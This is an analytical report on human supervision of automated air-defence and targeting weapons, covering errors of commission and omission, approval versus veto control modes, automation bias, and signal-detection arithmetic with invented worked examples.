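# Errors of Commission and Omission in Human Supervision of Automated Weapons

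## The two errors and the two ways of supervising a weapon

In an automated weapon, software does some of the work of finding, identifying and attacking a target. Armed forces put people in charge of such weapons partly to catch the software's mistakes, but those people also make mistakes, which automation researchers sort into two types. In an *error of commission*, the supervisor does something wrong, typically by following a mistaken recommendation from the machine. In an *error of omission*, the supervisor fails to do something needed, because the machine gave no alert or they did not step in. The distinction comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and writers on air defence and AI targeting have since adopted it.

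Soldiers call an attack an "engagement". A *wrongful engagement* is an attack on a person, aircraft or object that nobody should have attacked. A *missed engagement* is a failure to attack or intercept something that should have been attacked or intercepted. Quite often, an error of commission causes a missed engagement or an error of omission causes a wrongful one, because of the role the weapon's designers gave the human in the decision to fire.

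### One aircraft, two control modes

In an invented case, an air-defence battery guards an airfield. Its radar detects an aircraft forty kilometres away, flying low and fast straight towards the battery, and the software opens a "track", the running record of one object's position and speed. The aircraft is a friendly jet returning with a broken transponder, the radio device that identifies a plane as friendly by answering a coded query. The software receives no answer, compares the speed and heading with its stored profiles, and labels the track hostile. A second screen in the cabin shows the day's flight plan, which has a jet due back along that corridor at about that minute.

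Suppose the battery runs in *approval mode*, in which the weapon fires only if a human says yes. A recommendation to launch appears next to the label. The supervisor has seen a long run of correct recommendations, and she presses the button without looking at the flight plan. The missile shoots down the jet. This is an error of commission, because she followed a wrong recommendation when the evidence against it was within reach.

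In *veto mode* the weapon fires unless a human stops it in time. The jet, the transponder and the label are the same as before, but the label now comes with a twenty-second countdown. The supervisor is busy with another track, or she sees the countdown and assumes that the software is right. She does nothing, and the missile launches. The same software mistake kills the same pilot, but this time the supervisor's error is one of omission.

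The two modes are commonly called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with AI in general, defines the first as approving each decision and the second as monitoring and intervening on exceptions. Its account of how each arrangement fails fits the invented battery rather well. People who must approve every case start rubber-stamping when the cases come fast, and monitoring depends on vigilance, which decays. Rubber-stamping means approving without care, so approval mode tends to go wrong by commission. In veto mode, an operator who has lost vigilance fails to intervene, and the weapon fires.

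The "loop" phrases are ambiguous, though. People apply "in the loop" to almost any arrangement that involves a human, and accounts of real incidents can differ on which mode was running. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the operators in the Patriot missile shootdowns as "in the loop", with final authority to fire, while other accounts describe a veto. "Approval" and "veto" are safer terms because readers can tell from them what happens if the human does nothing.

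What happens on silence also shapes the missed engagements:

| Control mode | Wrongful engagement | Missed engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** (silence means no shot) | The supervisor says yes to a wrong target: **commission** | The supervisor lets a correct recommendation lapse, or does not notice a threat that the software left unflagged: **omission**. Or the supervisor refuses a correct recommendation: a wrong act *against* the machine's advice |
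| **Veto** (silence means a shot) | The supervisor does nothing while the software attacks a wrong target: **omission** | The supervisor vetoes a correct attack: a wrong act *against* the machine's advice. Or the supervisor does not notice a threat that the software left unflagged: **omission** |

One rule generates most of the table. An omission leaves the default in place, and only an act overturns it. Once the software has picked a target, the default is "no shot" in approval mode and "shot" in veto mode, so the same passivity produces opposite outcomes. For a threat that the software never picked, the default is "no shot" in both modes, and that kind of omission looks the same in either. (A supervisor with a manual firing control can also shoot at the wrong aircraft unprompted. The table leaves that out and covers only targets that the software proposes or overlooks.)

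An armed force can therefore change its mix of human errors without anyone becoming more or less careful. If it switches a battery from approval to veto, operators can no longer wrongly approve an attack, but they can fail to veto one. A tally of commissions and omissions means little without the mode in which each occurred.

### What automation researchers mean by the words

The standard definitions come from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, defines omission errors as failures to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. Commission errors happen when people follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

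Skitka's scoring rules define the two errors more precisely. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Participants could make an omission error when, for example, a gauge went into its red zone and the aid announced nothing. Skitka scored an error only if the participant did nothing; pressing the wrong button did not count, because it showed that the participant had noticed the event. Participants could make a commission error when the aid announced a problem that the instruments contradicted, and Skitka scored an error if they did what the aid directed.

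These rules don't fit weapons perfectly. Under the omission rule, a supervisor who notices a mistaken launch but then hits the wrong control, too late to save the aircraft, has made no omission, though the result for the pilot is the same as if the supervisor had missed the launch. Omissions are also harder to attribute to automation. As Skitka points out, a commission error in her sense is logically possible only where there is an aid to follow, while people miss things with or without one. Showing that automation *caused* an omission therefore requires comparing people who had the aid with people who did not. Researchers can do this in a laboratory, but after a real shootdown investigators have only one crew and one event, so they can only conjecture that the crew would have caught the mistake without the machine.

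Veto mode is even harder to fit to these definitions. In a classic omission error, the machine gives no alert, whereas in veto mode the software displays a countdown but doesn't flag its own mistake. A supervisor who watches the countdown and trusts it is psychologically very close to a student who obeys a bad directive, because both have seen the machine's output and gone along with it. Her failure to act therefore resembles commission if errors are classified by what the person was thinking, but it is an omission if they are classified by what she did. Classifying by action is more workable, since an investigator can usually establish whether someone pressed a button, but much less easily why.

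Skitka noticed a related confound in her early experiments. The aid always recommended doing something, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or doing something else. A participant who followed the aid might have trusted it too much, or might just have preferred action to inaction. She designed later scenario studies to separate these explanations. In one scenario, a car's computer reported that all was well while the gauges showed an overheating engine.

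The weapons version of that scenario is a hostile aircraft that the software has labelled friendly. The supervisor accepts the label and holds fire. Her error resembles commission because she followed a wrong output, but it also resembles omission because she failed to respond to a threat that the machine did not flag. Classified by what she did, it is an omission, and it results in a missed engagement. But it comes from the same deference to the machine as wrongly saying yes in approval mode, so anyone who takes omissions as a sign of too little trust in the machine will misread it.

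Human-factors researchers also distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when the machine gives an alarm, from *reliance*, which is not acting when it gives none. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission and too much reliance to errors of omission, at least where the absence of an alarm means that the machine has found nothing. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) accordingly treats "overcompliance" as another name for errors of commission and sets it beside overreliance. In veto mode the correspondence fails again, because a supervisor can overcomply by doing nothing.

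### Three senses of the same words

So far "commission" and "omission" have described the supervisor's conduct. People also use them loosely for the outcome, calling it "a commission" to shoot a friendly aircraft and "an omission" to let a missile through. The outcome depends on the whole weapon system, meaning the radar, the software, the crew and the rules the crew works under. In the invented case, only the human's error changed, and the outcome was a wrongful engagement both times. The software also made the same mistake both times, a *false alarm*, which is a report of a threat that is not there. A detector's opposite mistake, failing to report a threat that is there, is a *miss*.

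The outcome can even occur with little or no human error. If the supervisor had no screen showing the flight plan, she would have no reason to doubt the label. The jet would still be shot down, but it would be hard to say what she did wrong. A wrongful engagement alone therefore does not show that the supervisor erred, let alone how.

The third sense is moral. Philosophers distinguish *doing* harm from *allowing* it, as between pushing someone into a river and failing to pull them out, and they disagree about how much the distinction matters. Ordinary judgment seems to follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a survey experiment on cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, cites research that consistently finds people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If that carries over to weapons, people will blame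 a supervisor in veto mode less than one in approval mode for the same pilot's death.

Whether she *should* is a separate question, and the psychological label cannot settle it. Switching the battery into veto mode was an act. If the supervisor did it herself at the start of her shift, her later silence completed something she had started, which is quite different from watching a stranger drown. However we judge her, the armed force that owns the battery shot the aircraft down in both versions, so an individual's omission can be part of an organisation's action.

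### The levels of automation

Approval and veto are neighbouring steps on a longer ladder. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. Four of the levels in between matter most for weapons:

- Level 3: the computer filters the options down to a few.
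- Level 4: the computer suggests one option.
- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- Level 6: the computer allows the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.

A *decision-support system*, software that recommends or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person, is at level 3 or 4. It may put a building at the top of a list, but people have to carry out any attack by other means. Approval mode is level 5 and veto mode is level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the human learns of it afterwards or not at all.

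Level 3 deserves more attention than it usually gets. One weapon can operate at several levels at once. The invented battery's software might discard everything it classes as a bird or an airliner (level 3), then recommend a launch against one of the remaining tracks and wait for approval (level 5). Its supervisor approves every shot but never sees what the filter removed. Approval mode therefore gives her a check on the software's false alarms but almost no check on its misses, unless she has another way of looking at the sky.

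The scale is also coarse. Critics have complained that it gives designers no guidance on which level to use, though its inventors never meant it to. A bigger gap for this report is that it leaves out how much time the supervisor has. A veto window of two minutes and one of two seconds both count as level 6, but nobody can consult a flight plan in two seconds, so a supervisor who stays silent in that time could hardly have done the task. The same is true when a supervisor must give approval by a deadline. The level determines which type of error is possible, but whether it is fair to call it an error depends largely on the time allowed.

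### Too much trust and too little

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, people with this bias watch both the system and the task less closely, give the system more responsibility than its designers intended and, in severe cases, accept its output despite contradictory evidence. Kahn et al. write that the bias most often appears as an error of omission or commission.

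The bias is a tendency that can produce the errors, but a single error does not prove that the tendency exists. If an aid is right 95 times in 100, a supervisor who has no other source of information and follows it every time will be wrong five times, and no one in her position could do better. To call those five errors bias, one must show that she had better information and neglected it. Skitka could show this because her participants knew that the gauges were never wrong. No air-defence crew has an instrument like that, so bias is much harder to diagnose outside the laboratory.

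The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice although it is as good as or better than one's own judgment. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which used it more narrowly for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In one of the studies, people played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some of them first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw the results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was paid for accuracy. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had just watched it beat a human. Dietvorst and his co-authors attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both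 make the same mistake.

This is narrower than the way many people now use the phrase. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that others cite the paper as evidence on how often people use algorithms in general, when it concerns the effect of seeing one err. They report in their own title that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Participants in the earlier study also made a single choice in advance for all ten forecasts, whereas a weapon's supervisor judges track by track under time pressure. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, describe the broader phenomenon in plainer words, calling it *misuse* when operators over-rely on an automated aid and *disuse* when they under-use it.

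Rejecting good advice doesn't properly fit either of Skitka's original errors, because both start with a machine that has failed, and here the machine has worked. In her terms, a supervisor who follows a wrong directive makes an error of commission, and one who does nothing because the machine wrongly stayed silent makes an error of omission. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues treat bias against the automation as a separate case. The table above similarly separates wrong acts "against the machine's advice". A mistaken veto is a commission in the broad sense, since the supervisor did something wrong, but it comes from too little trust, and training crews to doubt the machine would presumably make it more common.

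Distrust can cause wrongful engagements as well as missed ones. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues discuss the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and attacked. If so, the crew wrongly attacked because it overruled a machine that was right. This may not have been algorithm aversion as Dietvorst and his co-authors define it, which depends on having seen the machine err, because stress and misreading could produce the same rejection. Kahn and colleagues also note that a crew that relies heavily on its software cannot at the same time be averse to it, but a crew that does not over-rely on it is not necessarily averse and may be using it about as much as is warranted.

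## How the errors are counted and given weights

Whether a supervisor trusts her software too much or too little depends on how often the software is right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *Signal detection theory* combines the two in one calculation. Engineers developed it in the early 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later borrowed it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to yes-or-no questions, from whether a patient has cancer to whether an approaching plane intends to attack a ship. It suits supervised weapons because, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, the same measures can describe a human, a machine, or the two working together.

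### Sensitivity and the threshold

Suppose that a battery's software boils down everything it knows about a track (speed, height, heading, transponder reply) to a single score, which is higher the more hostile the track looks. Hostile aircraft tend to score high and friendly ones low, but the two groups overlap. A friendly jet with a broken transponder can outscore a hostile one that flies slowly along an airline route. So the software needs a threshold. It raises an alarm for every track that scores above the threshold and stays silent about the rest, which gives four possible results:

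| | Track is hostile | Track is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Silence** | Miss | Correct rejection |

"Friendly" here means anything that should not be attacked, including airliners. The *hit rate* is the share of hostile tracks that set off an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of friendly tracks that do.

Better software shrinks the overlap, but someone still has to choose a threshold. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this point about algorithms that select airline passengers for extra screening. However accurate the algorithm is, some harmless passengers will score as high as some dangerous ones.

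If the designers lower the threshold to catch more hostile aircraft, the software will inevitably flag more friendly ones too. Swets and his co-authors illustrate this trade-off with mammograms. If a radiologist orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, she might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. With a threshold of 2%, she might catch 95% of cancers but wrongly alarm 50% of healthy women.

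Improving *sensitivity*, the ability to tell the two groups apart, can reduce both errors. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which general radiologists read mammograms first unaided and later with a checklist and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%, or improved both rates by smaller amounts.

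The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A d′ of 0 means that the detector cannot tell the groups apart. For convenience, the formula assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, which may be false for any particular radar. The two mammogram thresholds above both give a d′ of about 1.7, so the second radiologist is as good at seeing tumours as the first but demands less evidence.

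### Where the threshold should go

Take one track with a known score. If the battery fires, the expected cost is the probability that the track is friendly times the cost of a wrongful engagement. If it holds fire, the expected cost is the probability that the track is hostile times the cost of a missed one. Firing makes sense when the second figure is larger. After some rearranging with Bayes's rule, this becomes a condition on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often hostile tracks produce that score than friendly tracks do. The battery should fire if the ratio exceeds

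β* = [P(friendly) / P(hostile)] × [cost of a wrongful engagement / cost of a missed engagement]

The first bracket depends on the *base rate*, the share of observed objects that are hostile. The second is the *cost ratio*, or how many times worse a force considers a wrongful engagement than a missed one. A high β* means a strict threshold for engaging.

Swets and his colleagues credit the general formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who published it in 1954. The general formula also counts the benefits of correct decisions, whereas the one above gives correct outcomes a weight of zero. This keeps the arithmetic short but isn't quite accurate for weapons, because even a correct launch uses an expensive interceptor and can give away the battery's position. A force doesn't have to put a figure on either error, since only the ratio of their weights matters.

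If 99 of every 100 tracks are friendly and the two errors are equally bad, β* is 99. This means the battery should fire only if a hostile aircraft is at least 99 times as likely as a friendly one to produce the observed score. If shooting down a friend is ten times as bad as letting an enemy through, β* rises to 990. In terms of probability, the battery should fire once the track is more likely than not to be hostile if the errors are equally bad, and once the probability exceeds about 91% if shooting down a friend is ten times as bad. β* is high even when the errors are equally bad because hostile aircraft are rare, so it takes a lot of evidence to raise the probability to 50%.

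### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A battery tracks 1,000 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile. Its software has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, for a d′ of about 3.7, far higher than the radiologists' d′. On average it raises 9.5 true alarms (0.95 × 10) and 19.8 false ones (0.02 × 990). Only about a third of its alarms are right, despite the low false-alarm rate, because there are 99 friendly aircraft for every hostile one.

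In the same example, a supervisor in approval mode would stop 80% of the false alarms and wrongly reject 10% of the true ones. In veto mode, she would stop only 30% of the false alarms but veto only 2% of the true ones.

| | Wrongful engagements | Missed engagements |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval mode** | 19.8 × 0.20 = 3.96 | 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45 |
| **Veto mode** | 19.8 × 0.70 = 13.86 | 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.69 |
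| **No supervisor** | 19.8 | 0.5 |

The 0.5 in every row is the hostile traffic the software never flagged. The example assumes the supervisor doesn't spot any of it herself.

Wrongful engagements more than tripled, from 3.96 in approval mode to 13.86 in veto mode. The supervisor's errors are commissions in approval mode and omissions in veto mode, so a report that counted only commissions would wrongly suggest that switching to veto mode had eliminated the problem.

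Veto mode produces 9.9 more wrongful engagements than approval mode and 0.76 fewer missed ones. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that veto mode does less harm than approval mode only if a missed engagement is more than about 13 times as bad as a wrongful one. That may be true when the battery protects a city against nuclear missiles, but it's hard to believe when it protects an airfield full of returning jets. By the same method, removing the supervisor is better than veto mode only if a missed engagement is more than about 31 times as bad.

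The figure of 13 comes from made-up percentages, so it is not an estimate for real batteries. The same method would work with real data, if anyone has them. An analyst would count how many extra errors of one type a change produces and how many of the other type it prevents, then judge whether the trade is worthwhile.

The supervisor is also a detector, with her own sensitivity (d′). In approval mode she passes 90% of true alarms and 20% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. In the invented veto mode she passes 98% and 70%, for a d′ of about 1.5. Veto mode therefore makes her more lenient and also worse at telling true alarms from false ones, perhaps because she has less time to look. If her d′ had stayed at 2.1 while she still vetoed only 2% of the true alarms, she would have stopped about 53% of the false ones rather than 30%, and the break-even figure would have dropped from 13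 to about 7. An order to be more cautious moves her threshold, but she needs more time or better information to regain the lost sensitivity.

### How the base rate changes the answer

In the next table, the software's two rates and the supervisor's percentages stay the same, and only the number of hostile aircraft among the 1,000 tracks changes.

| Hostile tracks | Alarms that are right | Approval: wrongful / missed | Veto: wrongful / missed | Veto costs less if a missed engagement is worse by a factor of more than |
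|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.0 / 0.15 | 14.0 / 0.07 | 131 |
| 10 | 32% | 4.0 / 1.45 | 13.9 / 0.69 | 13 |
| 100 | 84% | 3.6 / 14.5 | 12.6 / 6.9 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 98% | 2.0 / 72.5 | 7.0 / 34.5 | 0.13 |

In the last row, veto mode is the better choice even if a wrongful engagement is up to seven times worse than a missed one. The software, the supervisor and the force's values are the same in every row, and only the traffic differs. A battery might be in the first row on an ordinary patrol and in the last during a mass raid, so which mode is safer depends on the traffic.

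The table's weakness is that it holds the supervisor's behaviour fixed. In the first row only one alarm in 22 is real, and after a few weeks of that she would presumably dismiss alarms more readily than in the fourth row, where nearly all are real. People do adjust to base rates and payoffs, but usually too little. Locke and Robinson call this "conservatism", which in this literature means that the threshold adjusts too little, not that it is necessarily cautious. They reanalysed an experiment in which people told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high one. On a scale where 0 favours neither answer, the best threshold was −0.4. The healthy participants averaged −0.13, about a third of the way there.

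If supervisors behave the same way, they will approve too many attacks when threats are rare and too few when threats are common. Extrapolating from tones and small rewards to missiles is a large step, but it gives a reason to expect wrongful engagements in quiet periods even if supervisors place no special trust in machines. A supervisor who doesn't fully take in how rare hostile aircraft are will approve too many attacks even if she judges every track herself.

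### Compliance, reliance and two detectors in a row

The distinction between complying with alarms and relying on silence comes from the engineer Joachim Meyer's paper *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). How far a supervisor should do each depends on how often the alarms or the silences are right. In the worked example, 32% of alarms are right. The figure for silences is 99.95%, because only 0.5 of about 971 unflagged tracks are hostile. A sensible supervisor would therefore check every alarm and mostly leave the unflagged tracks alone. Asking her whether she "trusts the system" would get a muddled answer, because she should trust its silences far more than its alarms.

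Even so, the aid misses one hostile aircraft in twenty, so her reliance on its silence produces errors of omission, although it is reasonable for each track. Experiments suggest that when an aid gives many false alarms, people become less willing to rely on its silences as well as its alarms.

The threshold formula can also express both attitudes. Before the software has done anything, the odds are 99 to 1 that a track is friendly. They fall to about 2 to 1 after an alarm and rise to about 1,940 to 1 after a silence. If both kinds of error have equal weight, those odds are also the best thresholds for the supervisor's other evidence, provided that it is independent of the software's. She should require modest evidence to confirm an alarm and overwhelming evidence to attack a track that the software has ignored. Earlier research suggests that people move their threshold in the right direction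 after the aid gives its verdict, but not far enough, according to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), which set out to test that model. A person can therefore follow a machine's mistakes and still, on average, give its verdicts too little weight.

Sorkin and Woods's *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985) is an early analysis of the human and the alarm as a single system, written with factories, power plants and airliner cockpits in mind. In their model, the alarm and the human each monitor a separate noisy channel, and the two channels are partly correlated. The alarm makes a preliminary decision, which the human then confirms or overrules. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best hit and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best one for the pair, whose performance depends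 heavily on how the threshold interacts with the human's way of monitoring.

Suppose that the two errors are equally bad in the example of the invented battery, so the force wants as few errors as possible. The software's current threshold corresponds to a β of about 2.1, which is far too lenient for a weapon that fires on its own. It would be right only if a missed engagement were about 46 times worse than a wrongful one. The best β for the software alone is 99, which lowers its hit rate to 0.73 and its false-alarm rate to about 0.001. It then makes about 3.7 errors per 1,000 tracks instead of 20.3.

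If the supervisor from approval mode now checks the software's alarms, the total drops only from 3.7 to 3.6, because the software has become so strict that it leaves her hardly any false alarms to stop, and she still rejects some true ones. Together they make the fewest errors, about 3.1, when the software's β is about 22. (She passes a fifth of the false alarms and nine-tenths of the true ones, and 99 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 22.) So software that fires alone should be stricter than software whose alarms a competent person checks, and a force that removes the person without raising the threshold will get far more wrongful engagements than necessary.

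Like the base-rate table, this calculation wrongly assumes that the supervisor is equally careful however many false alarms she sees. Sorkin and Woods argue that the alarm and the supervisor interact, so she becomes less careful as false alarms increase. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a later paper that cites their analysis, a human with an alarm may do better than a human alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. The paper also mentions the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore an alarm that is too often wrong. A competent supervisor justifies an alarm that goes off more readily, but the extra false alarms can make her less careful. The best setting depends on how busy she is, which can't be calculated from the formula.

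Detection also depends on how much the human's information overlaps with the alarm's. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997), people monitored a system alongside an automated alarm while doing a separate tracking task. Depending on the condition, the human and the alarm had separate, partly overlapping, or identical information. The more the information overlapped, the worse the pair became at detecting problems, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

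This may well be the most important part of the model for a weapon. If the supervisor of the friendly jet with the broken transponder sees only what the software sees, she will tend to make the same mistake, and her approval adds little. The flight plan helps because whatever broke the transponder did not also alter the plan. Her 80% success with false alarms in the worked example depends on the unstated assumption that she has a similar source to consult.

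### Which denominator

Every error rate is a count divided by something, and published rates differ in what they divide by. Swets and his co-authors separate *joint* events, such as "the track was friendly and the battery fired", from *conditional* ones, such as "the battery fired, given that the track was friendly". The 3.96 wrongful engagements in approval mode give at least four different rates:

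| Wrongful engagements as a share of | Rate in approval mode |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 tracks | 0.4% |
| The 990 friendly tracks | 0.4% |
| The 19.8 false alarms | 20% |
| The 12.5 engagements | 32% |

All four are correct. A general who wants to know how dangerous the airspace is for his own pilots needs the second. A psychologist studying how the supervisor responds to bad recommendations needs the third, because the supervisor could make that error only when the software gave her a bad recommendation. A lawyer might ask for the fourth.

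In approval mode the battery attacks 0.4% of friendly tracks and misses 14.5% of hostile ones. This produces 2.7 times as many wrongful engagements as missed ones, because there are 990 friendly aircraft and only ten hostile ones. The missed-engagement rate is still 36 times as high as the wrongful-engagement rate, since it is divided by the smaller number. Multiplying the two rates directly by the error weights therefore gives the wrong answer. Each rate first has to be converted to a count using the base rates.

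The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. The approval battery makes 4.0 wrongful engagements per 1,000 tracks in traffic with 10 hostile tracks, and the veto battery makes 12.6 in traffic with 100, so the approval battery looks safer. But the veto battery also fires at many more real enemies, so only 12% of its engagements are wrongful, against 32% for the approval battery. By that measure, the veto battery looks much more discriminating.

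Laboratory results need the same care. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students monitored a gauge for failures over 80 trials with an automated aid. One group's aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, and participants went along with 35% of those. That comes to about 11 trials each, which is 14% of all trials, 16% of all alarms or 28% of the trials without a failure. Another group's aid missed 32 failures, and participants went along with its silence in 5% of those cases. The 35% and the 5% are comparable in one important respect, because each group had 32 opportunities to follow the aid into a mistake. Many experiments have far fewer opportunities for one error than for the other. If they divide both counts by all trials, the error with more opportunities will look like the one that people are more prone to. Anyone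 who compares rates of commission and omission, whether from students or from the West Point cadets, should first check how many opportunities there were for each error.

Military statistics tend to use other denominators. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, writes that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003, and that misidentification was the reason for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. The denominator of the first figure is US casualties, not opportunities to shoot at a friend. If the enemy had killed more Americans, the 17% would have fallen even if soldiers had become no better at recognising their own side. The denominator of the second figure is civilian casualties. This figure shows, as CNA intends, that human judgment at the trigger is fallible, but it can't be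 used to calculate how often a soldier who looks at a civilian mistakes him for a fighter.

CNA proposes that states compare the rates of inadvertent engagements by autonomous and other weapons. The idea is sensible, but CNA doesn't specify the denominator of the rate. If forces use autonomous weapons mainly where there are few civilians, as CNA suggests they might at first, those weapons will make few errors per engagement even if they are worse at distinguishing civilians from combatants.

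### What the calculation leaves out

The formula requires both errors to be measured on one scale, and many people would refuse to say how many missed missiles are as bad as one downed airliner. Anyone willing to answer would have to average over very different events, since a missed engagement may lead to the loss of a fuel truck or a city. A force can avoid stating a ratio by adopting another goal that Swets and his colleagues list, which is to set the highest tolerable false-positive probability and then catch as many true cases as possible. Suppose the force requires the invented software to flag no more than one in 1,000 friendly aircraft. The software then has to use a β of about 99 and misses 27% of the hostile aircraft. But if 10 in every 1,000 tracks are hostile, someone who thinks the two errors equally bad would choose the same threshold. The limit therefore implies a ratio even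 if nobody stated one, and that ratio changes with the proportion of hostile tracks.

The theory also treats every event as either signal or noise. Parasuraman and his co-authors object that events often don't fit neatly into either category, and their "fuzzy" version allows an event to belong partly to each. A plausible military example is a reconnaissance drone that may or may not be guiding artillery. Labeling it simply "hostile" decides the difficult question of how to classify it before the calculation starts.

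Adaptation is a bigger problem for weapons than for mammograms, because tumours don't change in response to the radiologist's threshold. The model treats the two bell curves as fixed, but a pilot who learns what the software looks for can fly an airliner's route at an airliner's height and speed. This moves the hostile curve closer to the friendly one and lowers d′. The hit rate from last year's trials then reflects tactics the enemy no longer uses. The threshold can even change the base rate, if the enemy sends more of whatever it lets through.

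These rates also depend on knowing what each target really was. Hospitals can establish this through surgery and follow-up, yet Swets and his co-authors still warn about errors in the "truth data", the record of which cases were truly positive. If that record is wrong, so is every rate in this section. In war there is often no record for the tracks that nobody attacked, so the base rate is largely a guess. In the invented example, guessing 1 hostile track instead of 10 moves the break-even figure from 13 to 131. Swets and his colleagues also caution against using the test under evaluation to help establish the truth, because the test is then partly compared with itself, which inflates its measured accuracy. Similarly, if a force records the people it has killed as hostile because its system labelled them so, its statistics will show very few wrongful engagements however many there were.

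## Why a wrongful attack usually weighs more than a missed one

The threshold formula works with any estimate of how much worse one error is than the other, so a force has to get that estimate elsewhere. Forces rarely state one, but their rules sometimes show which error they fear more. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the US Army's manual now lets Patriot crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. The manual's stated reason is to reduce "the risk of fratricide", or friendly fire. Crews may choose manual or automatic mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars), and they typically choose automatic.

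A strict rule for engaging targets does not by itself prove that one wrongful engagement is much worse than one missed engagement, because the rarity of enemies could also explain the rule. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter. To show that a wrongful engagement is worse, we need reasons that would still hold if friends and enemies were equally common.

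### The military reasons

The usual starting point is that a wrongful attack is irreversible, but this favours holding fire only while the battery can still shoot later. If it waits ten seconds, a transponder may reply or headquarters may call in that time. Once the last chance to intercept an enemy bomber has passed, the failure to fire is irreversible too.

The argument that a force can attack a missed target later is mostly the same argument over a longer period. It works for a parked truck, and fairly well for an aircraft that has to fly home, but not for a ballistic missile. Brookings quotes Larry Lewis of CNA recommending "tactical patience", which means letting an unmanned platform move closer to check whether a threat is real. If waiting turns out to be a mistake, the force loses a machine, whereas a crewed ship that tries the same thing risks its crew.

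Both wrongful and missed attacks can kill civilians or people on one's own side, so their relative weight depends on how likely each is to kill and how many. Suppose a friendly jet carries two people, and a hostile jet that gets through has a 10% chance of killing ten, or one on average. (The interceptor's reliability doesn't affect the comparison, since it has to hit to do either harm or good.) If only deaths count, a wrongful attack is twice as bad as a missed one, and the battery should fire once the probability that the track is hostile exceeds 67%. If the hostile jet has a 50% chance of killing ten people, a wrongful attack is only 0.4 times as bad as a missed one, and the threshold falls to 29%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a wrongful attack can weigh more, because many missed targets would have done no harm, whereas a missile that hits a friendly aircraft nearly always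 does.

The war in Afghanistan offers some evidence about this trade-off. Lewis describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. From 2009 the international force there changed how it planned operations, for example by first establishing what normal civilian activity looked like in an area. Lewis reports fewer civilian casualties and no apparent harm to the mission. Either the force got better at telling civilians from fighters, or it let more fighters go and this did little damage. We cannot tell from the figures which explanation is right, and the finding of no apparent harm is weak because fighters whom nobody attacked often leave no record.

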